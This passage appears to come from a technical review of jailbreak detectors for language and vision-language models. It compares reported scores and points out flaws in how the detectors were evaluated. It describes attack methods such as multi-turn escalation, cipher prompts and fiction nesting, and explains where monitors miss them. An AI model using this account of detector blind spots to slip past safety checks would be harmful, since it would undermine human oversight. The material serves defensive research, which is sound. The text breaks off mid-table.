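JailDAM doesn't use the protected model's hidden states, so it can also screen inputs to models available to outsiders only through an interface. Nian and colleagues gave safety policies to OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it list concepts associated with each kind of harm. For privacy violations, these included "tracking pixels" and "phishing attempts". They turned the concepts into vectors with CLIP, a separate network that represents pictures and text in a shared space.

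For each new input, JailDAM computes CLIP embeddings $E$ of the text and of the picture and compares each with the stored concepts $P$:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{E\,P^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the embeddings. $Z$ describes which harmful concepts the input most resembles. An autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs tries to reconstruct these similarities, and a large reconstruction error raises the alarm. JailDAM is therefore a one-class detector, although the list of concepts gives it some information about harm that a purely one-class method lacks.

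JailDAM also updates its bank of concepts during use. When an input resembles none of the stored concepts, JailDAM replaces the least-used one with the part of the input's embedding that the bank does not account for. Nian and colleagues intend this to capture new kinds of attack. However, an unfamiliar harmless picture could trigger the same replacement, so unusual traffic might gradually fill the bank with harmless material.

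### Representational Contrastive Scoring

Hua and colleagues' method, Representational Contrastive Scoring, uses the protected model's hidden states and examples of harmless and harmful inputs. It takes the last-token state at one middle layer, reduces it to 256 numbers with a small trained network, and computes a contrastive score from either Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.

The training objective for the small network has two parts. One pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes inputs from different datasets apart. The other separates the average harmless input from the average harmful one:

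$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\left(0,\; m - \lVert \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}\rVert\right)$$

This penalty is zero when the two averages are at least a distance $m$ apart. Hua and colleagues gave it five times the weight of the dataset term.

The projection improved results more on some models than on others. On LLaVA-1.6, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 0.950 on the full 4,096 numbers and 0.986 after the projection. On InternVL3, a newer open model, the corresponding figures at one layer were 0.810 and 0.950. A badly designed projection could be worse than none, as when Hua and colleagues trained the LLaVA network without the separation term and the AUROC was 0.906.

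They designed the main test to include unfamiliar data on both sides:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 500 from Alpaca, 282 from OpenAssistant, 218 with pictures from MM-Vet | 300 from AdvBench, 150 DAN prompts, 550 with pictures from JailbreakV-28K |
| Test | 250 from XSTest, 300 from FigTxt, 450 with pictures from VizWiz | 200 from XSTest, 350 from FigTxt, 200 with altered pixels, 150 FigStep attacks from JailbreakV-28K |

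XSTest is a text-only collection of harmful questions and harmless ones that look dangerous. FigTxt is also text-only, while VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people. The training set includes two attack types from JailbreakV-28K, and FigStep appears only in the test set.

Hua and colleagues trained the projection 20 times from different random starting points. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for one layer of each model.

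| Model and layer | Score | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Lowest false-alarm rate in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, layer 16 | Mahalanobis | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 97.2% ± 1.1 | 15.2% ± 5.2 | 2.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6, layer 16 | Nearest-neighbour | 0.977 ± 0.009 | 94.1% ± 3.6 | 10.1% ± 6.1 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | Mahalanobis | 0.981 ± 0.006 | 98.2% ± 0.8 | 24.2% ± 4.9 | 8.8% |
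| Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | Nearest-neighbour | 0.961 ± 0.018 | 96.3% ± 1.7 | 18.7% ± 5.2 | 7.9% |
| InternVL3, layer 21 | Mahalanobis | 0.962 ± 0.006 | 95.2% ± 0.6 | 17.0% ± 2.7 | 10.4% |
| InternVL3, layer 21 | Nearest-neighbour | 0.926 ± 0.041 | 97.5% ± 1.4 | 15.5% ± 4.1 | 10.7% |

The scores rank harmful inputs above harmless ones very well, but the false-alarm rates are high. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs were attacks, the nearest-neighbour version on LLaVA would catch 94 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The Mahalanobis version would catch 97 and raise about 1,500.

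Part of the problem is the threshold, which Hua and colleagues chose on held-out training data to balance accuracy and F1. The harmless test data came from other collections. They argue that an operator could instead set a limit such as 1% false alarms, and that an AUROC near 0.99 implies a high detection rate even then. That doesn't follow, because a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a strict threshold.

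On LLaVA, the nearest-neighbour version's false-alarm rate could easily be 4% in one training run and 16% in another because of random choices in training alone. Hua and colleagues attribute this spread to training a network of about a million parameters on just 2,000 examples, and they expect more data to reduce it. Until then, an operator would need fresh harmless inputs to check whether a particular run had produced a low false-alarm rate.

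The results provide less evidence about image attacks than the overall detection rates suggest, because only 350 of the 900 harmful test inputs contain a picture and only 150 are FigStep attacks. Hua and colleagues do not report a separate detection rate for FigStep, but the overall rates set a lower limit. On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version missed about 25 harmful inputs on average, so even if all of them were FigStep attacks, it caught about 83% of the 150. The same calculation gives at least 65% for the nearest-neighbour version. The method therefore generalises to an attack type absent from training, though perhaps less well than the overall 94% to 97% suggests.

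On the same test with LLaVA, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.901 and JailDAM 0.789. HiddenDetect caught 80% of harmful inputs with a 17% false-alarm rate. The Mahalanobis version caught many more at a similar false-alarm rate, but it had the advantage of 1,000 labelled harmful examples, including 550 with pictures. The nearest-neighbour version adds about 4% to the time LLaVA takes to process the prompt, and the Mahalanobis version adds 5.5%.

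### Neighbour ranks for pictures

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector that tracks the ranks of a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours across layers, needs only a new reference bank to handle pictures. Zhang and colleagues built one from 300 harmless and 300 harmful picture-text pairs. The harmless pairs are 250 examples from VQA, a collection of questions about pictures, and 50 pseudo-malicious examples from the USB benchmark. The harmful pairs combine requests from AdvBench with a matching picture for each, generated with Stable Diffusion.

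They compared MTK with six other detectors on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL, using harmless test inputs from MM-Vet, a benchmark of general questions about pictures. These are the AUROCs for MTK, HiddenDetect and JailDAM:

| Model | Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | JailbreakV-28K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | MTK | 0.911 | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.940 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | HiddenDetect | 0.968 | 0.877 | 0.938 | 0.928 |
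| LLaVA-1.6 | JailDAM | 0.612 | 0.671 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Qwen-VL | MTK | 0.818 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.924 |
| Qwen-VL | HiddenDetect | 0.774 | 0.980 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-VL | JailDAM | 0.519 | 0.634 | 0.627 | 0.593 |

MTK had the highest average on both models, but its lead over HiddenDetect on LLaVA was small. It was weakest on MM-SafetyBench, with an AUROC of 0.818 on Qwen-VL.

MTK's ranks could partly reflect whether a picture is synthetic rather than whether the prompt is harmful, because all the harmful references in the bank have generated pictures, while most of the harmless ones have photographs. This can't fully explain its results, since MTK did best on FigImg, whose pictures show text and resemble neither group. A bank with generated pictures in both halves would test for this effect directly.

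### False alarms on pseudo-malicious pictures

A detector could easily flag a picture of a bomb-shaped cake with a question about how to bake it, even though the input is harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested for such false positives by replacing the harmless test inputs with pseudo-malicious ones from USB. They used MM-SafetyBench for the attacks.

They report the false-alarm rate and the precision, but not the detection rate. If this test used equal numbers of harmless inputs and jailbreaks, as their other tests did, the detection rate is $PF/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the precision and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. The last column of the table applies this formula to the LLaVA results.

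| Detector | False alarms, Qwen-VL | False alarms, LLaVA | Precision, LLaVA | Implied detection rate, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 7.3% | 1.4% | 95.4% | 29% |
| CIDER | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 2% |
| ECSO | 24.7% | 14.7% | 71.4% | 37% |
| MirrorCheck | 18.3% | 21.0% | 76.9% | 70% |
| HiddenDetect | 11.5% | 23.4% | 57.7% | 32% |
| JailDAM | 21.4% | 27.1% | 62.4% | 45% |
| JailGuard | 23.6% | 44.5% | 58.6% | 63% |

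MTK raised by far the fewest false alarms, but on this calculation it missed about 70% of the attacks on LLaVA. Its 84.6% precision on Qwen-VL implies a detection rate of about 40%. On LLaVA, MTK would still be clearly better than HiddenDetect, which caught a similar share of attacks but raised 17 times as many false alarms. The comparison with MirrorCheck is less clear, because MirrorCheck caught more than twice as many attacks as MTK. These estimates depend heavily on the balance of the test set. If it had about three harmless inputs for every attack, MTK's detection rate would be close to 90%.

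MTK's bank also included 50 USB examples, which probably helped it detect others from the same benchmark. An operator would need similar examples from real traffic to expect the same result.

JailGuard's high false-alarm rate has a different cause. JailGuard changes the input slightly several times, for example by rotating the picture, and flags the input if the model's answers differ too much. Hua and colleagues found that this method wrongly flags harmless pictures that are hard to read. When asked to read a blurry CAPTCHA, the model gave a different string of characters each time, so JailGuard flagged the input.

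### Why JailDAM's scores disagree

JailDAM's AUROC is 0.955 in one experiment, 0.789 in another and about 0.6 in a third.

| Experiment | Harmless test inputs | Harmful test inputs | JailDAM's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, following JailDAM's own setup | MM-Vet | MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, JailbreakV-28K | 0.955 |
| Hua and colleagues, mixed test | XSTest, FigTxt, VizWiz | XSTest, FigTxt, altered pixels, FigStep | 0.789 |
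| Zhang and colleagues | MM-Vet | MM-SafetyBench, FigImg, JailbreakV-28K | 0.627 and 0.593 |

The choice of harmless data may explain the fall from 0.955 to 0.789. In JailDAM's own setup, the autoencoder is trained on one part of MM-Vet, and the harmless test inputs come from the rest. In the mixed test, the harmless inputs come from collections that weren't used to train the autoencoder, so it may reconstruct them poorly too.

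The implementations may also differ. The version that Hua and colleagues describe for their mixed test feeds the CLIP embeddings directly to the autoencoder, with no bank of harmful concepts and no updates during use. The score of 0.789 may therefore come from a simpler method than the one Nian and colleagues designed. Adding a second autoencoder for harmful inputs raised the score to 0.915.

The gap between 0.955 and about 0.6 is harder to explain because the test data are so similar. With harmless inputs from MM-Vet and attacks from MM-SafetyBench, Hua and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.913, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.612 and 0.519. The training data are the most likely cause. Zhang and colleagues' bank for MTK takes most of its harmless examples from VQA. If they trained JailDAM on the same examples, the harmless inputs from MM-Vet would have been unfamiliar to it.

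Random variation probably contributes too. JailDAM uses CLIP embeddings and does not use the protected model, so its score on a given set of inputs should be the same for LLaVA and Qwen-VL. But Zhang and colleagues' two results for MM-SafetyBench differ by 0.093. Retraining the autoencoder, drawing a different sample of inputs, or updating the concepts in a different order could produce such a gap.

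Published scores for HiddenDetect vary similarly, even though it has no autoencoder to train. On LLaVA and MM-SafetyBench, its AUROC was 0.997 in Jiang and colleagues' tests, 0.968 in Zhang and colleagues' and 0.827 in Hua and colleagues' version of the JailDAM setup. The last two both used harmless inputs from MM-Vet. On Qwen-VL, Jiang and colleagues found FigImg much harder to detect than MM-SafetyBench, while Zhang and colleagues found the reverse. The list of refusal words, the range of layers and the prompt format could affect the result. These differences are as large as many gaps between competing detectors, so a ranking that combines scores from separate papers would be unreliable.

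### Near-perfect scores from a simple distance

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies an autoencoder to safety signals from LLaVA's hidden states and reports almost perfect detection of image attacks, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on each of five attacks. One of them, MML, encrypts the request across the picture and text and has the model decode it. Another, JOOD, transforms the input into an unfamiliar form, which should make it easier for an anomaly detector to catch.

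Hua and colleagues showed that a much simpler method can get a similar score. They fitted a one-class Mahalanobis distance to LLaVA's last-token states at layer 16 for 414 harmless examples from MM-Vet, using no harmful examples and no learned projection. They tested it on the remaining fifth of MM-Vet, about 100 inputs, and the three attack collections from JailDAM's setup. The AUROC was 0.994, compared with JailDAM's 0.955. A one-class score based on the three nearest neighbours reached 0.964.

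The distance works so well because all the harmless inputs, in training and testing, come from one dataset, MM-Vet. With only 414 examples, most of the 4,096 directions have no variance except the small amount that regularisation adds, so any displacement along them greatly increases the distance. New MM-Vet questions probably have only small displacements there, while inputs from elsewhere have larger ones whether or not they are harmful, so the detector can succeed just by separating MM-Vet questions from other inputs.

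A comparison with FLAVA, a general image-and-text network separate from the protected model, supports this explanation. Mahalanobis distance on FLAVA's embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.977 in the same setup, so separating the two groups hardly requires the protected model's own states. On Hua and colleagues' mixed test, a classifier trained on FLAVA embeddings with labelled harmful examples reached only 0.617. Hua and colleagues also plotted LLaVA's hidden states and found that harmless and harmful inputs formed clearly separate groups in JailDAM's setup but overlapped substantially when more datasets were included.

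In JailDAM's setup, a detector that recognised only MM-Vet and gave every other input the same high score would have a perfect AUROC of 1. If half the harmless test inputs came from other datasets, those inputs would get the same score as the attacks, and the AUROC would fall to 0.75. JailDAM's own AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71 when Hua and colleagues added medical pictures and plain text instructions to the harmless test set.

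## Experiments with long conversations, many-shot prompts and streams of requests

An attacker can spread a forbidden request over several messages. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes how gradual escalation, reframing and changes of role can get unsafe intent past checks on single messages. For example, a conversation might start with the history of a poison, turn to how chemists identified it, and end with "Could you expand on the third point?" A detector that scores only the last message receives just an innocent request for detail.

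A hidden-state detector can avoid this by running on the whole conversation, because the last-token state can draw on every earlier message and on the model's own answers. But if the reference set contains only single prompts, a 20-message conversation may look anomalous just because it is long. False alarms also accumulate when the detector checks every turn. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 9.6% of harmless ten-turn conversations.

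### Adding the conversation's history

Qiu and Li measured how much JDPI, their prototype detector, benefits from conversation history. They used the multi-turn version of TomGibbs, which splits its cipher instructions over several messages. They replayed each conversation and counted it as flagged if JDPI's score crossed the threshold at any turn.

| Text scored at each turn | Harmful conversations missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
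|---|---|---|---|
| Latest user message only | 6.3% | 51.2% | 77.2% |
| All user messages so far | 4.2% | 22.0% | 89.3% |

Both error rates fell with history, which changing the threshold alone could not have done. A message written in cipher probably means little without the earlier message that explains the cipher. Even with history, JDPI raised twice as many false alarms as it did when the same requests arrived as single complete prompts (11%). Qiu and Li kept the threshold they had chosen for complete prompts, and a conversation gives the detector's score several chances to cross it. A linear classifier on the same vectors did worse and flagged every conversation, with or without history. History may help more or less with gradual escalation, since ciphers are a special case, or with a detector that uses the protected model's hidden states, which JDPI does not.

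A developer with many labelled conversations can instead train a classifier on the text. Hu and colleagues built one that summarises each message separately and then compares the summaries. In a test on 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of jailbreak conversations with 95.9% precision. Such a classifier learns to recognise escalation from labels, which an anomaly detector is meant to work without.

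### Gradients in real and synthetic dialogue

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested the gradient-based detector GradSafe on conversations. GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" to a prompt $x$ and computes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply. The score is

$$S(x) = \cos\left(g(x),\, g_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

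where $g(x)$ is the gradient for a selected set of parameters and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. At each turn, Sheta and colleagues joined the latest $W$ user messages and scored them together. The highest score at any turn became the conversation's score. They left out the model's answers.

The attacks were 537 conversations from MHJ, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B with $W = 3$ when the attacks were compared with 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on topics such as cooking and travel. The AUROC was 0.76 when they were compared with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a log of chatbot use. A threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

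Length explains some of this difference. The synthetic conversations mostly had two turns, while Sheta and colleagues matched the WildChat sample to the lengths of the attacks, so the real conversations had more chances to produce a high score. The WildChat sample also contained some jailbreak templates, which the researchers kept among the harmless conversations because real traffic includes them, so some of the false alarms, though probably not most, were arguably correct.

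They then varied how many messages they scored together, and tried a second attack and a second model. They used WildChat as the harmless set throughout.

| User messages scored together | AUROC, MHJ on Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Crescendo on Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, MHJ on Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
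| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, more context made detection of MHJ attacks worse. Even in conversations with at least seven user messages, the AUROC fell from 0.862 when scoring single messages to 0.741 when scoring the whole history. Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, since harmless messages add gradients that point away from the unsafe direction. They tried to remove the harmless part by subtracting a score for the context or projecting out harmless directions, but both methods made detection worse. On Qwen, scoring the whole history worked best, so dilution is not a general rule. Even the best setting in the table caught only 51% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate.

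The Crescendo column covers 149 successful attacks by an automated attacker that escalates gradually. Most values in the column are well below 0.5, which means the detector rated these attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The attacker had not optimised its messages against the detector, but it wrote in a neutral, formal style and approached the subject through history, fiction or policy. The harmful content typically appeared only in the model's answers. A hidden-state detector run on the full conversation might do better because it would have those answers in context.

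### A guarantee for whole conversations

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tracks a score from turn to turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. The score combines the output of an existing guard classifier with a nearest-neighbour distance, which is the average distance from the latest message or answer to its five closest harmless references in a separate text model's embeddings. Conf-Guard therefore doesn't use the protected model's hidden states, though the same distance could be applied to them.

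Conf-Guard sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a rule with a guaranteed success rate. The designer replays $n$ malicious conversations, each labeled with the turn when the jailbreak happens. For a target detection rate $\gamma$, the designer chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of them in time. With 60 conversations and a target of 95%, $(n+1)\gamma$ is 57.95, so the threshold must stop at least 58. Conf-Guard then has at least a 95% chance of stopping a new malicious conversation before a harmful answer reaches the user.

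The guarantee covers missed attacks but not false alarms, so a system that ended every conversation would satisfy it. With only 15 calibration conversations, the rule does end every conversation, because a 95% target would require stopping 15.2 of the 15. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set could give a lower rate.

The main assumption is that the new malicious conversation and the calibration ones are exchangeable, meaning they would be equally likely to occur in any order. This allows turns within a conversation to depend on one another, so an attacker may adapt to the model's answers. But a new attack technique can break the assumption. When Conf-Guard was calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the detection rate met its target in most cases but not all.

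The experiments compared Conf-Guard with six or seven guard classifiers, with each threshold set so that 5% of harmless conversations were refused. The table gives the share of malicious conversations that got through, first when the system could check each answer before showing it and then when it had to decide before the model answered. "Best classifier" means the one with the lowest rate in each test.

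| Source of attacks | Conf-Guard, checking answers | Best classifier, checking answers | Conf-Guard, before answers | Best classifier, before answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (MHJ) | 19.8% | 31.4% | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Gemini models | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT models | 3.8% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Conf-Guard helped most on the attacks written by people, where the harmless conversations came from WildChat. These attacks were also the hardest to detect, and most got past the version that decides before the model answers. For that version, an attack counts as missed if the model answers the first malicious prompt, even if the answer is harmless, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. The percentages for MHJ are consistent with a test set of 86 conversations, in which case Conf-Guard's lead of 11.6 percentage points when checking answers would be ten conversations.

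In a test with Gemini models, the distance score by itself caused fewer false refusals than the probability from the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 at the same target detection rate. The test may have been easier for the score than real use, because the harmless references and harmless test conversations probably came from the same generator.

### Many-shot prompts

Many-shot prompts get the model to continue the pattern of compliance in their sample dialogues. Sheta and colleagues' experiments don't include such prompts, and neither do those on TrajGuard, the detector that monitors answers. The closest test is Liu and colleagues' use of ICA, an attack that relies on only a few examples. ICA succeeded in 34% to 76% of attempts on four undefended models. TrajGuard reduced this to 11% on Mistral-7B and at most 1% on the other three. However, the text classifier Llama Guard 3 blocked every ICA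 attack, so these prompts were easy to recognise without hidden states.

Results from prompts with a few examples may not hold for prompts with hundreds. A one-class detector fitted to short prompts would probably flag a many-shot prompt because of its length and format, but it might also flag a harmless transcript pasted in for a summary. A fair test would need harmless prompts of the same length and layout. Text classifiers can instead miss harmful content in long prompts. Hu and colleagues' system keeps at most 256 tokens of each message, so it would discard most of a many-shot prompt sent as one message.

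### Following the answer token by token

TrajGuard scores the hidden states of the answer, so it can detect even a request written in cipher. The model has to recover the request's meaning to answer it. How soon the signal appears depends on the model. In Liu and colleagues' plots, the average jailbreak crossed the alarm threshold almost immediately on Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

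Scores for single tokens are noisy, so TrajGuard smooths them before raising an alarm. At each of eight layers, it averages the scores of the last eight tokens after removing extreme values. It then averages over the layers to get $a_t$ and updates a running score:

$$p_t = \alpha\, a_t + (1-\alpha)\, p_{t-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly the running score responds to changes in $a_t$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.3$, the threshold is 6, and $a_t$ jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there. The running score rises to 3.0, 5.1, 6.6, 7.6 and 8.3. TrajGuard requires three consecutive values above the threshold, so it raises the alarm at the fifth token. If $a_t$ fell back to 0 after the third token, the running score would drop to 4.6 and there would be no alarm.

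When an alarm is raised, TrajGuard pauses the answer and uses the protected model to judge whether the exchange is safe. If the verdict is safe, TrajGuard resets the running score and the answer continues. Because this judge makes the final decision, the distance score mainly saves time. On Vicuna-7B, calling the judge every 40 tokens without any distance score gave the same false-alarm rate as the full system, but added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190.

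Liu and colleagues tested one multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, which succeeded in 68% to 85% of attempts without a defence and in 5% to 14% with TrajGuard. With Qwen3Guard, a guard classifier that checked only the prompt, it succeeded in 19% to 21%. TrajGuard was slowest to detect DeepInception, which nests the request inside layers of fiction. It raised the alarm after 86 tokens on average, by which time a user watching the answer appear could have read several sentences.

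### Six signals compared during generation

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, compared six signals on the same answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. None of the signals is a distance between hidden states. Four use attention entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. For attention weights $p_1, \dots, p_K$ on $K$ tokens, it is

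$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if it is evenly spread. The first signal is this entropy averaged over the latest eight tokens. The second is its absolute difference from the entropy at the end of the prompt, and the third compares that difference with its own recent average. The fourth, TERM's own signal, rescales the difference and accumulates it over time. The other two measure the model's uncertainty about the next token, using either the entropy of its predictions or the probability of its top choice.

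The test used 550 pseudo-malicious prompts and 650 jailbreaks from seven families. Dang and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless training examples triggered an alarm within 32 tokens. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that had been detected by each point, averaged over models and attack families.

| Signal | Before the first token | By step 4 | By step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
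| Accumulated change in attention entropy | 41.8% | 64.9% | 77.3% |
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Change relative to its recent average | 0.0% | 39.9% | 43.6% |
| Entropy of next-token predictions | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| Uncertainty of the top prediction | 2.7% | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| Absolute change in attention entropy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Accumulating the signal made detection faster but raised the detection rate by only two percentage points by the end. False-alarm rates on new harmless prompts were similar, at 4.4% for the accumulated signal and 5.1% for plain attention entropy. Both signals caught over a third of the jailbreaks before the model wrote anything, so a large part of what they measure comes from the prompt.

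The accumulated signal's result also depends on labelled attacks. TERM originally treated an increase in entropy as suspicious, and with that rule the signal caught almost no jailbreaks. The figures in the table come from a version in which the direction was chosen to fit the data. An operator without examples of attacks would not have known whether to flag increases or decreases.

The choice of harmless data also affects the results here. In a separate comparison, attention entropy at many layers separated plain harmful requests from school mathematics problems almost perfectly. When Dang and colleagues replaced the mathematics problems with ordinary harmless instructions, the AUROC at many layers fell to around 0.5, because the signal had mostly distinguished mathematics from other text.

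### Testing batches of requests

An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts or conversations, sending variations until one works. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* cites 2026 work by Davies and colleagues, who found that these attempts get past even the strongest defences that check one interaction at a time. The paper proposes comparing the hidden states of a whole batch of prompts with those of an attack-free reference set, using a two-sample test to check whether the two groups could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

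Averaging over a batch of prompts can reveal a shift too small to notice in one prompt. Suppose attacks are shifted by half a standard deviation in some direction. A single attack would look ordinary. But the average of 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so the average of 100 attacks would be five standard errors from the normal mean. If only 10% of the batch were attacks, the average would shift by 0.05 standard deviations, and reaching five standard errors would take 10,000 prompts.

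The paper's adaptive test searches for the features that best distinguish the batch from the reference, so it can respond to new attacks and show an analyst where in the activations the difference lies. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also showed that jailbreaks form two groups in nearly perpendicular directions, one of prompts with elaborate scaffolding and one of direct requests. Harmless prompts divide the same way, so part of the pattern reflects how people write rather than what they want.

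Calibration limits how often the test raises an alarm when the batch comes from the reference distribution. It does not limit false alarms when harmless traffic changes, for example when students start asking about an exam. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so an operator still has to find the prompts that caused it.

### Recognising a new source of attacks

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) ask a narrower question, which is whether a stream containing only attack prompts comes from a known attack method or a new one. An operator could use the answer to decide when to update existing defences.

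Their detector, Persist-3, projects the model's hidden states onto at most 32 principal components and fits a Mahalanobis distance to each known attack method. It then converts each distance into a p-value by comparing it with the distances of $n_k$ stored prompts from method $k$:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{stored prompts at least as far away as } x\}}{n_k + 1}$$

If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, the p-value is 0.05. The evidence against method $k$ is $-\log p_k$, here about 3.0. Persist-3 averages this evidence over the latest ten prompts for each method, then takes the lowest average. It raises an alarm if that value stays above a threshold for three consecutive prompts. Persist-3 uses the lowest average because prompts from one known method are usually far from all the other methods. An alarm therefore requires even the best-matching method to fit the recent prompts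 poorly.

If a single new prompt from method $k$ is exchangeable with the stored ones, the chance that its p-value is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. Qian and colleagues also bound the false-alarm rate of the full rule, but only for thresholds above the average evidence that a known method produces against itself. They choose the threshold from validation data, so the theory doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate in use. The theory also assumes that prompts are independent and come from one method at a time. An attacker who revises each prompt after a failure would violate this assumption.

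A second theorem gives a minimum detection rate, which depends on the margin by which the new method's average evidence exceeds the threshold for its closest known method. With ten known methods, 99 stored prompts for each and a margin of 3, the minimum rate is 99% at any given point once 12 prompts from the new method have arrived. At a margin of 2 the minimum falls to 31%, and at 1.5 the theorem gives no guarantee.

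Qian and colleagues tested the detection of new attack methods by hiding one of eleven methods at a time. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the hidden method halfway through. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.5% to 62.7%. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. Across the eleven methods, detection had a correlation of 0.98 with the margin over the nearest known method. A new attack that resembles an old one is therefore hard to recognise as new, though existing defences may already catch it.

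They also added the detectors to MTK, the nearest-neighbour method that tracks ranks across layers. In recorded streams for Llama-2-7B, MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, far fewer than one might expect from its mean AUROC of 0.940 on that model. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding the cumulative version instead raised it to 49.7%. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review, and the calculation assumes this review always prevents a harmful answer. Every 100 additional reviews stopped seven or eight more of the originally successful attacks.

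These streams contained only attacks. A run of recipe questions would also differ from every known attack method, so Persist-3 would probably report it as a new source. An operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, and harmless prompts mistaken for attacks at that stage could still trigger the alarm.

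## Comparisons of layers and token positions

A 32-layer model produces 32 hidden states for every token of a prompt, and a distance score can work well on some of them and badly on others. Researchers have recommended layers near the start, in the middle and near the end of the network. They disagree partly because they compared different kinds of prompts, and an odd string of characters tends to stand out at a different depth than a harmful meaning.

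### Choosing a layer from near-identical questions

Representational Contrastive Scoring, the contrastive detector for vision-language models, uses one middle layer. Hua and colleagues chose the layer using SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of almost identically worded questions, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmless question is how to "snipe" the best deals on the shopping site Shopee, and the harmful one is how to snipe someone there. The questions in a pair barely differ in topic or style, so a layer that separates harmful from harmless questions has to do so mainly by meaning.

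They compute three measures at each layer from the last-token states:

- The margin is the width of the gap that a flat boundary leaves between the harmless and harmful questions.
- The silhouette compares a question's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$. It equals $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all questions, and approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart.
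- The separation ratio is the distance between the two group means divided by the average distance between members of the same group.

Suppose the states had one coordinate, with harmless questions at 0 and 2 and harmful ones at 6 and 8. The margin would be 4, the average silhouette 0.66 and the ratio 3. If another layer had the same arrangement at ten times the scale, its margin would be 40, but the silhouette and ratio wouldn't change. The margin as defined therefore favours layers with large activations, even if they don't separate the questions any better.

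To combine the measures, Hua and colleagues subtract each one's median over all layers and divide by its interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values). They then convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 and average the three:

$$G_\ell = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m}\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\tilde m_\ell}}, \qquad \tilde m_\ell = \frac{m_\ell-\mathrm{median}(m)}{\mathrm{IQR}(m)}$$

A layer that is average on every measure scores 0.5. In LLaVA's language model, which has 32 layers, layers 16, 15 and 14 scored highest, at 0.799, 0.789 and 0.780. In Qwen2.5-VL, which has 28 layers, the procedure selected layers 20 to 22.

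This score had a correlation above 0.8 with detector performance across all layers of each model. Much of that correlation could come from identifying the layers that work badly, which is easier than choosing between neighbouring layers that work well. For the Mahalanobis version, the three chosen layers of LLaVA had similar AUROCs of 0.974, 0.980 and 0.986. The nearest-neighbour version had a false-alarm rate of about 16.5% at layers 14 and 15 and 10.1% at layer 16, but the rate varied by about 6 percentage points between training runs.

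Hua and colleagues also repeated the selection on LLaVA with other prompts, in case an operator had no matched pairs.

| Prompts used to choose the layer | Top three layers | Rank correlation with the SGXSTest scores |
|---|---|---|
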